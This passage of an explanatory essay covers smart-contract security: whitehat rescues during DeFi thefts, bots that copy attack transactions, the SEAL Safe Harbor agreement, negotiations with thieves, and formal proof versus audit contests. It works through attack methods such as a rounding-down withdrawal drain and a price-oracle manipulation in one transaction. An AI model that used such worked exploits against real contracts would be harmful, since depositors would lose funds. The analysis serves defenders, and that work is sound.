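Other rescuers have saved larger sums. In December 2021, the Gelato team and its helpers rescued $27 million at risk in Sorbet Finance, according to a Code4rena page that summarizes the post-mortem.

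### Racing a thief

Most rescuers start after the attacker has begun taking funds. When an attacker began draining the DAO in June 2016, a group of developers who called themselves Robin Hood used the same re-entrancy fault to withdraw the remaining money. They recovered most of it, but had to move it into offshoots of the DAO that ran the same faulty code, so it was still vulnerable. Rescuers therefore need a secure contract to hold the money as well as a way to withdraw it.

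In July 2017 a thief found that anyone could become the owner of certain Parity wallets by calling their setup function, a fault much like the later one in Wormhole. The thief took about 153,000 ether, then worth around $30 million, from three wallets. Whitehats used the same fault to empty other vulnerable wallets, securing about 377,000 ether along with other tokens, and returned the funds in new wallets. They could save so much because the funds were spread across many wallets, which the thief had to attack separately.

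When there are fewer targets, a rescue may save only a small part of the money. On 30 April 2022 a thief attacked Saddle Finance, an exchange protocol. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) lists a theft of about $9.7 million, a rescue of about $4 million about 28 minutes later, and another theft of about $1.6 million about 19 minutes after that. *Your Exploit is Mine* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the security firm BlockSec saved about $3.8 million and that the loss was $11 million. By either count, the rescuers saved about a quarter of the money.

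In August 2022, people took about $190 million from Nomad, a bridge that moved assets between blockchains. A faulty update had made it accept withdrawals that nobody had proved valid. People could copy an earlier thief's transaction, put in their own address, and send it again. Hundreds of accounts were used to do this. Some of the people involved later returned more than $30 million. Zhang and colleagues list a loss of $152 million, which may account for the returned money.

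A warning can also help thieves. In July 2023 attackers exploited a fault in some versions of the compiler for Vyper, a language for smart contracts. These versions produced re-entrancy locks that did not work, even when the contract's source code was correct. According to Shou and colleagues, the first attack on Curve, an exchange protocol that used Vyper, took $11 million, and later attacks on similar contracts took more than $60 million. While the attacks continued, Vyper's developers publicly named the faulty versions, which owners needed to know but attackers could use to find more targets. The operator of a bot known as c0ffeebabe.eth got ahead of one attacker and returned about 2,879 ether, worth around $5.4 million.

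The same operator intercepted about $2.6 million in April 2025, after a faulty update to the lending service Morpho's website exposed a user's funds. After the Balancer theft that November, StakeWise used its administrative powers to take back about $19 million of its own token from the thief. These powers meant StakeWise didn't have to act before the thief did, but its users have to trust it not to use them against them.

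The table gives approximate amounts. "Saved" includes money that people took and later returned.

| Case | At risk | Saved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAO, 2016 | $160 million | most of $100 million | $60 million, until the ledger change |
| Parity, 2017 | 530,000 ether, plus tokens | 377,000 ether, plus tokens | 153,000 ether |
| Lien, 2020 | $9.6 million | $9.6 million | none |
| Saddle, 2022 | $15 million | $4 million | $11 million |
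| Nomad, 2022 | $190 million | over $30 million | over $150 million |
| Curve and similar contracts, 2023 | over $70 million | $5.4 million by one bot operator | most of the rest, before other returns |
| Morpho, 2025 | $2.6 million | $2.6 million | none |

### Telling a rescue from a theft

A rescue and a theft can look identical on the blockchain, because in both cases a stranger exploits a fault and takes other people's money. On 22 June 2016, the day after the Robin Hood group began its rescue, cryptonewz (2016) reported that the DAO's ether was in several accounts, some with unknown owners. Depositors who looked at those accounts couldn't tell which belonged to the rescuers.

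Some rescues are unintended. In August 2021 a thief attacked Punk Protocol, but a bot that copied any profitable transaction carried out the same attack first. Its owner returned the money. Zhang and colleagues point out that the bot wasn't designed to defend anything, so the rescue depended entirely on what the owner decided afterwards. At Nomad, some people who returned money may have planned to from the start, while others may have become afraid of the police.

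Rescuers can make their intentions clearer by contacting the team before they act, announcing the address that holds the money, and returning it promptly. A thief can also promise to return money, so a promise alone is weak evidence. A team that sees its funds disappear should probably treat this as theft until it has verified who holds them, but still give that person a safe way to get in touch.

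### Programs that counterattack

Because people react slowly, researchers have tried to automate rescues. The obvious method is to copy the thief's transaction and replace the thief's address with the rescuer's, as front-running bots do. To prevent this, thieves often write attack contracts that reject calls from anyone else.

Qin and colleagues built a program, Ape, that gets around such checks. It runs the original transaction and records the path through the code, then runs a copy from a different address to find where the path changes. Ape then builds a new version of the attack contract that follows the original path but sends the profit to Ape's operator, and checks that this version would make money. The process took 0.07 seconds on average in a live test that didn't send out the copies. On Ethereum, Ape finished 99.7% of the copies before the next block arrived.

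The researchers also replayed Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain transactions from the year ending in July 2022. Ape could have copied 35 known attacks, worth about $74 million on Ethereum and $22 million on BNB Smart Chain. It could also have profited from ordinary trades and from five undisclosed faults, one of them worth more than $28 million.

The study assumed that Ape's operator was a miner who could see every pending transaction and always go first, which is much more power than real defenders have. Ape also couldn't distinguish a thief from a whitehat. Of the 29 Ethereum transactions from known attacks that it could copy, 12 were described as rescues. The whitehats had sent 10 of these 12 privately, whereas about three quarters of the thefts had been public.

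Zhang and colleagues designed their program, Sting, specifically for defence. The October 2022 attack on Temple DAO shows the protections it had to overcome. The thief's contract accepted calls from only one wallet, required a number that would take 10 to 30 minutes to find, and disguised the address that would receive the money. Sting traces the thief's contracts, identifies the checks that protect them, and builds versions that omit those checks and pay the defender, so it doesn't need to find the number.

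Researchers tested Sting on 62 Ethereum attacks, most of them from 2021 and 2022, after excluding 24 that had causes such as stolen keys or took no money on Ethereum. For each attack, they recreated the blockchain as it was then, replaced the thief's transaction with Sting's, and checked whether it took the same funds. Simply copying the thief's transaction worked in 12 cases, replacing the thief's addresses throughout worked in 45, and the full method worked in 54. The full method took a median of 0.29 seconds and at most 8.5 seconds, not counting the time needed to spot the attack.

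The 54 attacks that Sting succeeded against had cost about $1.5 billion, but $900 million of that was from one attack in 2018. The eight it failed against had cost about $1 billion, including $611 million from Poly Network and $152 million from Nomad. Its 87% success rate therefore overstates the share of the money it would have saved. Five of the eight attacks required transactions in separate blocks, and three required cryptographic signatures or proofs that Sting could not produce.

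### What private transactions do to the results

Sting can only copy an attack that it detects in time, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect one sent privately. Shou and colleagues ran a defence based on Sting for more than six months and examined 158 attack transactions from January 2023 to May 2024. Only 17 had been visible before they took effect. Bots that tried to get ahead of attackers had rescued less than $31.5 million, or 8.7% of the total loss.

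If Sting could counter 87% of visible attacks, and 17 of the 158 attacks were visible, it would stop about 9% of all the attacks. That would still be worthwhile, since such a program costs little to run. But more than 30% of the money rescued from the visible attacks went to fees because bots were bidding against one another.

Private transactions help a rescuer who acts before the thief, as in the Lien rescue, but they also hide a thief's transactions from defenders watching for an attack. As more thieves use them, defenders need other sources of warning.

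Shou and colleagues found that in 50 of 54 attacks, the thief put the attack contract on the blockchain at least a second before using it. Their program, BackRunner, copies the contract and tries to fill in missing details, such as how much money to borrow for the attack. It can then empty the vulnerable protocol before the thief does. After an attack, BackRunner also adapts the thief's method to other contracts with the same fault, as the Parity rescuers did by hand. In one case from 2023, the first attack took only $2,000, but later ones took more than $692,000.

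In a replay of past attacks, BackRunner could have rescued more than $410 million. In live use in December 2023 and May 2024, it helped rescue $11.2 million in 28 incidents. The difference partly reflects which attacks happened in those two months, but rescuing money live is also much harder. Of the $11.2 million, $7.2 million came from two incidents in which the researchers had to adjust the program's work by hand. BackRunner missed one opportunity to act before a theft because of a bug in the program, and skipped 17 later ones, mostly for lack of computing power.

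The researchers first tried to contact the developers, and acted without permission only after two hours without a reply. They then returned the money. Waiting that long is a reasonable precaution against causing harm, but it is far too slow if the thief attacks a few seconds after setting up the contract. An owner who wants help that quickly has to give permission in advance.

A thief can remove the warning by setting up the contract and using it in the same block, sending both steps privately. *BACKRUNNER* reports only four attack transactions in 18 months that ran while the contract was being set up, but the study is from 2024, and thieves can learn from such defences. *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (2025) lists private submission and attacks within a single block among the main reasons that outside monitoring fails. It proposes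 putting the detector on the blockchain to check transactions as they run.

A defender may also be able to disrupt an attack without taking the funds. *Protecting DeFi Platforms against Non-Price Flash Loan Attacks* (2025) describes FlashGuard, which sends a small amount of a token through a private relay to make the attack fail. This avoids the problem of custody, but FlashGuard must still detect the attack before it finishes.

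### How far an owner can rely on a rescue

A rescue limits the loss from an attack but doesn't make the underlying fault any less likely. Suppose the hypothetical lending protocol has an 8% chance of containing a critical fault, and a thief is sure to find any such fault and use it to take the full $50 million. Without a rescue, the expected loss is $4 million. If whitehats would respond to half of such attacks and save half the money each time, the expected loss falls to $3 million. That is a large benefit, but the chance of a critical fault is still 8%.

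These numbers are probably too high. Successful rescues make good stories and whitehats have reason to publish them, but nobody writes up a rescue that never began because no one was available to respond. The 8.7% that Shou and colleagues measured covers only one kind of rescue, but it is a better starting point than a list of famous successes.

A successful rescue should make the team more worried about the rest of its code. Suppose the team thinks there is an 80% chance that the code is good, with a 5% chance of a critical fault, and a 20% chance that it is poor, with a 20% chance of one. The overall chance of a critical fault is then 8%, with good and poor code each contributing 4 percentage points. Once a whitehat has rescued the funds from a critical fault, the code is therefore equally likely to be good or poor. If faults are independent for a given quality of code, the chance of another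 critical fault is now 12.5%.

The owner should therefore pay for another review before putting the money back. In November 2017, four months after the Parity rescue, another fault in the repaired wallet code permanently froze more than 500,000 ether. Lien was also attacked again, and this time no rescuer reached the funds first. Verichains' *LIEN FINANCE HACK ANALYSIS* reports that on 24 July 2026 an attacker registered a fraudulent group of bonds, created bonds with no real collateral, and sold them to Lien's pools for about $542,000.

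## Authorising and paying rescuers

A whitehat who empties a protocol to save its users' money does much the same thing as a thief. The Security Alliance, a non-profit that samczsun founded, warns that a rescue could count as unauthorised access or computer fraud, and that temporarily holding the money could count as unauthorised possession. Under the main computer crime laws in Britain and the United States, liability depends on whether access was authorised, so a good motive isn't a defence by itself. Lawyers can argue about whether calling a function that the programmer left open to everyone is unauthorised, but few rescuers would want to risk prosecution over it.

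According to Security Alliance's *SEAL Whitehat Safe Harbor*, whitehats were willing to help during the Nomad theft but stood by for hours because they had no legal protection. To address this, Security Alliance offers the Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement, in which a protocol gives advance permission to intervene to anyone who follows the agreement's terms.

### What the permission covers

The agreement is a public offer that the protocol publishes and registers on the blockchain. A whitehat accepts it by acting on its terms, without signing anything or contacting the team first. Most of the money in a protocol belongs to its users, so websites that give access to the protocol are also supposed to include users' consent to rescues in their terms of service.

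Security Alliance's draft *Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement & Related Materials* (2023), the main source for the clauses described here, allows a rescue only during an active exploit. The attack must have begun and still be a threat, or be very likely to begin at any moment. The whitehat must also be confident that an ordinary bug report would come too late. The agreement therefore covers a rescue when a thief's transaction is waiting in the mempool, but not when nobody is about to exploit the fault, however much money is exposed.

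The Security Alliance's advice to rescuers is stricter. It says that an attack probably isn't active if a person has had time to understand it, and that anyone with time to build their own exploit has time to call its emergency hotline. Taken literally, this would leave nearly all rescues to bots. The draft's definition is broader and clearly covers an attack like the one on Nomad, which went on for hours. The Lien rescue probably wouldn't have qualified under either, because no theft had begun, but Lien's team had given its own permission.

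The draft has a special provision for bots that copy any profitable transaction. If a bot carries out an attack before its owner knows about it, as happened at Punk Protocol, the owner can still qualify by returning the money.

Other whitehats must read and accept the terms before they act. They may touch only the contracts the protocol has listed, and they must not have started the attack themselves. They also promise that they are experienced, are not under sanctions, and won't send the rescue through a public mempool. Nobody can check all this in the middle of a theft, so in practice the agreement mainly protects people who have studied a protocol's terms beforehand.

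### Returning the money and collecting the reward

Each protocol names a recovery address in advance, and whitehats must send the rescued money there or lose the reward. The current terms, in Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor*, give them 72 hours to do so. In the 2023 draft, that limit applied only to bot owners, and everyone else had to return the money as promptly as practicable. Rescuers should also contact the protocol within six hours.

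Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor for Lawyers* recommends a standard reward of 10% of the recovered assets, up to $1 million, but each protocol can choose its own figures. Under the draft, the whitehat may first deduct reasonable costs, such as transaction fees, and the reward depends on the assets' dollar value at the time of the rescue.

Suppose a thief attacks the hypothetical lending protocol and a whitehat saves $20 million of its $50 million. Ten per cent would be $2 million, but the standard cap limits the reward to $1 million. The cap takes effect once $10 million is saved, so saving more earns nothing extra. This hardly matters if one transaction can move all the money, but it matters more if the money is spread across many contracts, as it was in the Parity rescue, and each one takes extra work.

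The team can pay the $1 million out of the rescued money, and the draft includes a request for users to agree to this. Depositors would then give up 5% of the $20 million, which is a good price for getting the rest back.

Some protocols let the whitehat keep the reward and return the remainder. The whitehat then doesn't have to trust the team, but the team can't check who the whitehat is before paying. The team has 15 days to pay, or to dispute an amount that the whitehat has kept. If they disagree about whether the whitehat deserves a reward at all, the case goes to three arbitrators in Singapore, and the loser pays the winner's legal fees. A rescuer who wants to stay anonymous would probably find arbitration very difficult.

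### What a rescuer still risks

A whitehat who tries and fails has much less protection. The draft gives consent to the attempt, but its promise not to sue covers only successful rescues. A whitehat who withdraws $20 million and then carelessly loses it to a bot gets no reward and may face a claim from the protocol or its users. Users accept in the terms of service that a rescue attempt may lose their tokens, which would help a careful rescuer's defence but isn't a promise not to sue.

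A successful rescuer may still face legal trouble, because the agreement can't bind prosecutors, regulators or outsiders who lose money because of the rescue. It may not bind every user either. Someone who deposits by calling the contract directly may never have seen the website's terms, and according to the draft itself, a vote by token holders might legally bind only those who voted in favour. A separate legal defence fund covers eligible researchers' fees, including when a protocol sues despite having adopted the agreement.

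The Security Alliance is too optimistic when it tells protocols that adopting the agreement carries little or no risk because the worst case is the theft that would have happened anyway. A whitehat could mistake an unusual but harmless transaction for an attack, or freeze money that a thief could not have reached. Under the draft, protocols acknowledge that a rescue attempt may lose or freeze tokens or disrupt the service. These risks still seem small compared with the risk of having nobody willing to step in.

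### The terms that adopters have chosen

ENS, which provides readable names for blockchain addresses, has adopted the agreement with much stricter terms than Lido. samczsun, dickson and Alexu set out these terms in *Adopt The SEAL Safe Harbor Agreement*, a proposal to ENS's token holders. *Safe Harbor*, from Lido, and *SEAL Safe Harbor*, from the lending protocol Euler, describe more generous rewards.

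| Protocol | Reward | Cap | Identity | Reward for saving $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard terms | 10% | $1 million | The protocol decides | $1 million |
| ENS | 10% | $250,000 | Legal name, identity and sanctions checks | $250,000 |
| Lido | 10% | $2 million | Anonymous by default | $2 million |
| Euler | 10% | $2.5 million | Identity check through Cantina | $2 million |

Lido's approach should attract more rescuers, since some people with the skills to stop a theft won't give their names. But Lido can still ask for identification if it suspects a breach of its rules, and it pays only if its token holders vote to. Payment is therefore less certain than the published percentage suggests. The $2 million cap covers all rescuers together. If one saved $20 million and another saved $5 million, they would receive $1.6 million and $400,000.

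ENS values a rescued name at half the standard yearly fee for each remaining year, up to five years. A three-letter name costs $640 a year, so one with five years left is valued at $1,600 and earns its rescuer $160, even if a collector would pay far more for it.

In Immunefi's variant, the whitehat sends the rescued money to a vault that the protocol controls on Immunefi's platform. The reward is up to 60% of the protocol's maximum bounty for a critical fault. In Immunefi's own programme that maximum is $50,000, so a rescuer could earn at most $30,000.

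A rescue reward lower than the bug bounty discourages a thief from starting an attack with one account and "rescuing" the money with another. The agreement forbids this, but an anonymous thief may be hard to catch. The Security Alliance therefore advises protocols to cap the rescue reward at or below their bug bounty, and ENS, Lido and Euler all set the two caps equal.

Setting the rescue cap equal to the maximum bounty works only if the team pays its bug bounties in full. A researcher who expects $50,000 for a report that could have earned $500,000 might earn more by faking a rescue, as might someone whose report would be an unpaid duplicate. The hypothetical team should probably set its rescue cap well below its maximum bounty and require rescuers to identify themselves before it pays them.

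### How much use the agreement has had

According to the Security Alliance's page, dated 2026, 29 protocols that together hold more than $20 billion in assets have adopted the agreement. That is few compared with the 593 bounty programmes in Immunefi's study. Harrison (2026), in *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave*, reports that the agreement was still on offer in November, when the Security Alliance had raised about $47,000 of the $370,000 it wanted for three other projects. A shortage of money wouldn't cancel existing agreements, but it could make it harder for the Security Alliance to help new protocols adopt one.

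The Security Alliance says its hotline and other whitehats have helped recover over $150 million from live attacks, but it doesn't say how much of this the agreement made possible. The November 2025 theft from Balancer, which had already adopted the agreement, is the best candidate for a real test of it. Whitehats saved a small part of the money, and Balancer appears to have offered them rewards under the agreement's terms in its plan for distributing what they saved.

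It is unclear whether a court has ever tested the agreement. The draft sends disputes to confidential arbitration, so a protocol and a rescuer could disagree over its meaning without the result becoming public. The most uncertain points, such as whether users have given up their claims, may stay unsettled until someone outside the agreement sues or a prosecutor brings charges.

### Bargains after a theft

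Without a prior agreement, a team may end up negotiating with whoever has its money. In March 2023 an attacker took about $197 million from Euler. The team offered to let the attacker keep 10%, then offered $1 million for information leading to an arrest. The attacker returned nearly everything over about three weeks. In July 2025 GMX paid its attacker a 10% reward and promised not to take legal action.

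Such offers are far more generous than rescuers' rewards. Ten per cent of Euler's loss was almost $20 million, while a whitehat who saved the same amount under Euler's current terms would get $2.5 million. Ten per cent of GMX's $40 million loss was $4 million, four times the standard cap for a rescue.

In September 2026, hackers chose their own reward after withdrawing about 4,000 bitcoin, worth $320 million, from Liquid Network, a system run by the company Blockstream to issue a coin tied to bitcoin's price. Greig (2026) reports in *‘White hat’ hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft* that they called themselves whitehats in a message attached to the transaction. They asked Blockstream to fix the fault before they returned anything, and suggested sending "most" of the money back. The next day, after Blockstream updated its software, they returned about 3,400 bitcoin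 and kept 598.5, worth about $47 million.

Asking for the repair first was sensible, because the returned money could otherwise have been attacked again. But the takers kept 15% without a prior agreement, and nothing suggests that another thief was about to strike, so they would have failed the Safe Harbor test even if Liquid had adopted it. CryptoDesk's *Liquid Network : 3 400 BTC restitués, 598 retenus* (2026) reports that Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, called the affair more extortion than whitehat hacking. CoinLab's *Liquid hackers move 598.5 stolen BTC for the first time* (2026) reports that the takers split the coins they had kept between two new addresses in late November. By then a fall in bitcoin's price had reduced the value of those coins to about $35.5 million.

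Teams have a strong argument for making these bargains. After a theft, getting 90% of the money back is much better for users than a police investigation that may recover nothing, and a thief who expects trouble laundering the money may be glad to settle. The objection is that each bargain makes the next theft more attractive, because would-be thieves learn that they can return most of the money if things go badly.

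The earlier example of a thief who cares only about money shows how large this effect could be. Stealing the hypothetical protocol's $50 million was worth $14.5 million on average, given a 30% chance of capture and a penalty equivalent to $10 million. If a thief who is about to be caught can always return the money, keep 10% and avoid punishment, the 30% chance of losing $10 million becomes a 30% chance of gaining $5 million. The value of the theft then rises to an average of $19 million.

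Offering no reward reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In 2026 an attacker took about $3.8 million from the exchange service Near Intents. White reports in *Near Intents exploited for $3.8 million, recovers all assets* that the team announced it had identified the attacker, the attacker returned everything the next day, and the team then stopped its investigation. In the hypothetical case, a thief who could count on the same treatment would value the theft at $17.5 million, still $3 million more than without it.

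These figures assume that prosecutors also leave the thief alone, which a protocol can't guarantee. Nobody knows how many thefts past deals with thieves have encouraged. But the objection seems right about the incentives, especially when a bug report earns at most $1 million and a negotiated return earns $5 million. A team could announce in advance that it will never pay a thief more than its bug bounty, but it would be hard to keep that promise with $50 million missing and a thief offering to return $45 million.

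## Choosing between formal proof and paid attackers

Rescues and negotiations deal with faults that everyone missed before launch. To launch with fewer faults, an owner can pay for formal proof, for people to attack the code, or for some of each.

### What each one establishes

A successful proof supports a claim of this form:

*For every starting state and every input that the model allows, property P holds.*

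A contest or bounty supports a different claim:

*These people, with this much effort and this reward, found these bugs.*

A bug report with a working proof of concept settles beyond argument that the code can do the harm described. The two also differ in other ways:

| | Formal proof | Contest or bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Executions covered | All that the model allows | Those that somebody tried or thought about |
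| Need for a specification | Essential, and every omission leaves a gap | Helpful but not essential |
| Faults outside the specification | Missed | Sometimes found |
| After a code change | Someone must rerun the proof and perhaps repair it | Nobody has examined the new code |
| Main cost | Skilled work, which grows with the complexity of the code | Prizes, which the owner sets or caps |
| What an outsider can check | The property, the assumptions and the proof | Each reported bug, but not how well people searched |

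The person running a prover can shrink the model, and the proof then covers only what the smaller model allows. *Formal Methods for Stellar DeFi* (Ziborov, 2025) gives an example in its rules for Blend, a lending protocol on the Stellar blockchain. One rule checks that users can't withdraw more than the amount they have queued and waited 21 days for. The queue can hold 20 requests, and the code loops through them. The sample settings make the prover assume that every loop ends after one iteration, so the rule can pass without the prover checking a withdrawal that uses up two requests.

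Such shortcuts are often necessary, since provers run out of time on complicated code. But an outsider who hears that a contract is "formally verified" should ask which properties the team proved and with what settings.

### Two faults in the lending protocol

Suppose the hypothetical lending protocol gives its depositors shares in a pool. The pool holds assets worth A and has issued S shares, so each share is worth A/S. A user who withdraws an amount x gives up s shares. The team wants to prove that a withdrawal never lowers the value of the remaining shares:

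(A − x) / (S − s) ≥ A / S

Multiplying out gives s ≥ xS/A. Shares come in whole numbers, so the code must round xS/A up. If it rounds down, it breaks the property whenever the division leaves a remainder, and a prover that handles the arithmetic exactly will return a counterexample.

A human reviewer could easily dismiss the same line. If the pool holds $50 million in 50 trillion shares, each share is worth a millionth of a dollar, and rounding down costs the pool less than that per withdrawal. The attacker would pay far more in transaction fees.

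But suppose a new market has only ten shares, worth $100 each. A user who withdraws $99 should give up 0.99 of a share, which rounds down to zero. The pool now holds $901, and the user can withdraw another $90 without giving up a share. Ten such withdrawals, each just under a tenth of what remains, take about 65% of the money and leave the user with all their shares. The proof rules this out even if nobody on the team has thought about nearly empty pools.

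Suppose the team also proves that nobody can seize a borrower's collateral unless the debt exceeds 80% of the collateral's value. The protocol gets that value from a price on an exchange, and the specification takes the price as given. *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) works through an attack on a contract of this kind, based on a theft of $3.1 million from the lender Deus Finance.

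The exchange holds 100 ether and $400,000, and the lender takes the ratio of the two, $4,000, as the price of ether. Trades on the exchange keep the product of its two balances constant. A borrower owes $100,000 and has put up 100 ether as collateral, so the loan is safe. The attacker then does the following in one transaction:

1. Sell 100 ether to the exchange for $200,000. The exchange now holds 200 ether and $200,000, so the price falls to $1,000.
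2. Seize the borrower's collateral. At the new price, 80% of it is worth $80,000, less than the debt, so the lender allows this. The attacker pays off the $100,000 debt and receives 100 ether, worth $400,000 anywhere else.
3. Reverse the first trade.

The attacker makes $300,000 before fees, and the proved property holds throughout. A reviewer who asks where the price comes from can find this fault. The team could then use an average price over a longer period and prove that no single transaction can move it. Formal proof can therefore help with this fault too, but only after somebody has thought of it.

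Reviewers are not especially good at finding such faults, though. In the contests that Zhang and colleagues studied, three quarters of the price-manipulation bugs had only one reporter, the highest share of any bug type. Among bugs that automatic tools couldn't detect, price manipulation accounted for 6% in contests but 34% in live contracts. This suggests that contests may often miss this type, although the 34% represents only 12 bugs.

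### Contest findings beyond automatic tools

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how many serious bugs the automatic tools of the time could not detect. They examined 462 high-severity bugs from 113 Code4rena contests between April 2021 and June 2022, and kept the 341 that an ordinary user of the contract could exploit. They counted a bug as detectable if it belonged to any of the 17 types that 37 existing tools could look for, assuming the tools worked perfectly.

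Even on this generous assumption, the tools could not have detected 271 of the 341 bugs, or 79.5%. The share was the same for 44 bugs in live contracts from the first half of 2022, 28 of which had led to attacks and 16 to bounties. To check their classification, the researchers ran two well-known tools on the bugs. Neither tool detected any bug classed as undetectable.

The 79.5% describes the bugs that remained by the time of the contest, and developers may already have removed many detectable ones, since they often run such tools while writing code. The figure is also old. *Neuroforger* (2026) uses language models to produce certified examples of a contract breaking a property. It cites evidence that modern reasoning models are rather good at predicting whether a contract satisfies a property written in plain language, but it also calls rigorous verification of contracts "extremely challenging"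 in practice.

The study doesn't measure what formal proof can do, because most of the tools checked every contract for the same few patterns, such as re-entrancy or numbers too large for their storage. A prover can check any property its user can state. The study's first example, a bug in the Redacted Cartel token that earned its finder $560,000, illustrates the difference between checking for fixed patterns and checking a stated property.

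In that contract, Alice could allow Bob to spend 10 of her tokens. If Eve then transferred zero tokens from Alice to Bob, the contract mistakenly calculated Eve's new allowance from Bob's, so Eve could spend 10 of Alice's tokens. Zhang and colleagues class this bug as so specific to one contract that no general test would find it. But a careful token specification might well include the property "a transfer never increases anyone's allowance", which would rule out the bug.

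The number of the 271 bugs that a proof would have prevented therefore depends on which properties someone would have written in advance. To measure it, one group would have to write a specification before a contest, without seeing any reports, and someone would then count how many of the bugs found in the contest violated it. The result would be more useful to an owner than the 79.5%.

### Contests in writing specifications

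A contest can also pay people to write the properties. Blend held one from 24 February to 17 March 2025, alongside an ordinary audit contest. Code4rena's *Blend V2 Audit + Certora Formal Verification details* (2025) lists total awards of $125,000, with up to $20,000 for properties that entrants checked with Certora's prover. Code4rena had earlier run a similar 14-day contest for Blockswap, with a $30,000 pool.

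The Blend contest covered five files of the backstop module, a fund that absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Certora graded the entries using mutated copies of the contract, each with a deliberate fault. Ziborov, whose team finished fourth, gives an example where a minus sign becomes a plus, so a user who queues a withdrawal gains shares instead of losing them. A property catches a mutation if it holds for the original code and fails for the mutated copy.

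Certora divided the $20,000 into three parts:

- **Coverage, $14,000.** This went to properties that caught hidden mutations, which entrants saw only after the contest.
- **Real bugs, $4,000.** People who had reported a valid bug in the audit contest could submit a property that the faulty code broke and a repaired version satisfied. A high-severity bug earned 10 points, a medium 3 and a low 1.
- **Participation, $2,000.** This went to properties that caught mutations published at the start.

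Certora scored each mutation with the audit-contest formula, using a factor of 0.9. Someone who was the only person to catch a mutation got 1 point, but if five people caught it, each got 0.13. If nobody submitted an acceptable property for a real bug, all the money for real bugs went to coverage.

According to Certora (2025), 21 participants in one contest wrote 996 rules, 229 of which caught at least one mutation. In a second contest, for the exchange protocol Aquarius, 26 participants wrote 1,627 rules, 456 of which caught at least one. About a quarter of the rules across the two contests therefore caught a mutation. In its account of the results, Certora does not report how many rules exposed a real bug.

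The Blend contest was very cheap, paying at most about $87 for each rule that caught a mutation. The professional verification in Certora's *Blend V1* (2025) took about seven weeks. But the two covered different code, and Certora had already set up the prover and written some basic properties for the contestants.

One of the rules Certora highlights checks that a deposit followed by an equal withdrawal leaves the pool unchanged. It caught three mutations, but it supplies both the number of tokens and the number of shares, so it checks only that the pool's records add and subtract them correctly. It would pass even if the code that converts tokens into shares rounded in the wrong direction.

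A high mutation score can't show that a specification is complete, because it reflects only the faults somebody chose to insert. If every mutation is a small change to one line, a specification could catch them all and still allow the price manipulation described above. A score of 45 out of 50 therefore doesn't mean that the specification would catch 90% of real bugs.

Mutation scoring also treats the original code as correct. Every property in the coverage category had to hold for the original, so a property that exposed a fault already in the code earned nothing there. Suppose the hypothetical team's code wrongly rounds down, and an entrant writes a rule requiring that result. A mutation that correctly rounds up would break the rule and earn the entrant points. Certora discouraged rules that merely copy the code, and reserved the right to drop mutations that only poor rules caught. The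 separate money for real bugs also helps, but it was only a fifth of the pool.

The hypothetical team can still learn from a poor score. If everyone's rules still pass when the code charges no interest, the specification is incomplete.

### The Balancer proofs

Balancer had used both formal proof and paid attackers before it lost its users' money to a rounding error in November 2025. Rekt's *Balancer* counts more than a dozen audit reports from four firms since 2020, as well as formal verification and a bounty that had run for years. It gives the total loss as about $128 million and traces about $111 million to the main attacker. The total comes from the security firm PeckShield and may include thefts by copycats. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the amount recovered at about $45 million.

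The number of audits is less impressive than it seems, because several of them did not cover the faulty calculation. The audit firm OpenZeppelin had reviewed versions written before Balancer's developers introduced the fault (Brener, Lo Buglio et al., 2025). In October 2021 Trail of Bits found the same fault in a different type of pool, but it couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it there, so it marked the severity as undetermined and recommended thorough testing of the rounding (*Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*, 2025). The next year it reviewed the type of pool that the thief later attacked, but the mathematical library was out of scope.

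Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) describes two properties of Balancer's pools that Certora had also proved in 2022. The first was that users' shares never added up to more than the recorded total, and the second was that nobody could create new shares without adding assets to the pool. Both are sensible properties, but the thief broke neither. The theft worked by making swaps slightly too cheap, which lowered the value of existing shares.

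With hindsight, Certora names two properties that would have caught the fault. One is that swapping a token for another and back should never leave the user with more than they started with. The other is that no operation should lower the value of a share, much like the property for the hypothetical lending protocol. The second is especially useful because a prover would need to find only one swap that lowered the share value, rather than the whole series of dozens of tiny swaps that the thief made.

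So checking a stated property could have caught the Balancer fault. That property was reasonable to state in 2022, since auditors had already raised the rounding problem and the developers had written in a code comment that its impact was "expected to be minimal". It is less clear whether the prover could have checked it. Certora had replaced the pool's mathematical functions with simpler versions to make the 2022 proofs manageable, and such simplifications can hide rounding errors. Even for Balancer's next version, Certora could show the swap-and-return property only on simplified pools, and used tests as well where the calculations were too complex.

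Trail of Bits recommends combining proof with fuzzing, which tests code on huge numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer can run the real arithmetic where a proof depends on a simplified version. It might still miss the few inputs that expose a bug, but the team can direct it at very small balances and other extremes.

Something similar happened to the lending protocol Compound. According to Zhang and colleagues, nine rounds of auditing and a formal verification missed an error in its interest calculation, which led to a loss of more than $80 million. Both cases show that an owner shouldn't treat "verified" as a general mark of quality. They don't show that proof is useless, since the proved properties may well have been true.

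### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, formal proof took so much work that owners could verify only a few properties of their most important code. A contest to verify the Rust programming language's standard library ran into this problem. In *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, the Rust Foundation reports that growth in handwritten specifications levelled off around October 2025, when they covered only a small part of the library. A team at Amazon then built a tool that automatically set up 16,748 checks, each of which runs a function on every possible input.

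Language models can now write much harder proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a model that wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for one stage of a compiler. Human experts had taken several months to write a comparable proof of about 4,200 lines.

Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, apply this to smart contracts. Ethereum runs bytecode, which a compiler produces from the programmer's source code and which is very hard to read. Their method gives each contract a readable model and a proof that the bytecode behaves like it:

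1. A script drafts the model from the source code. An AI agent fills in the missing parts, then runs the model and the bytecode on thousands of random inputs and corrects any differences.
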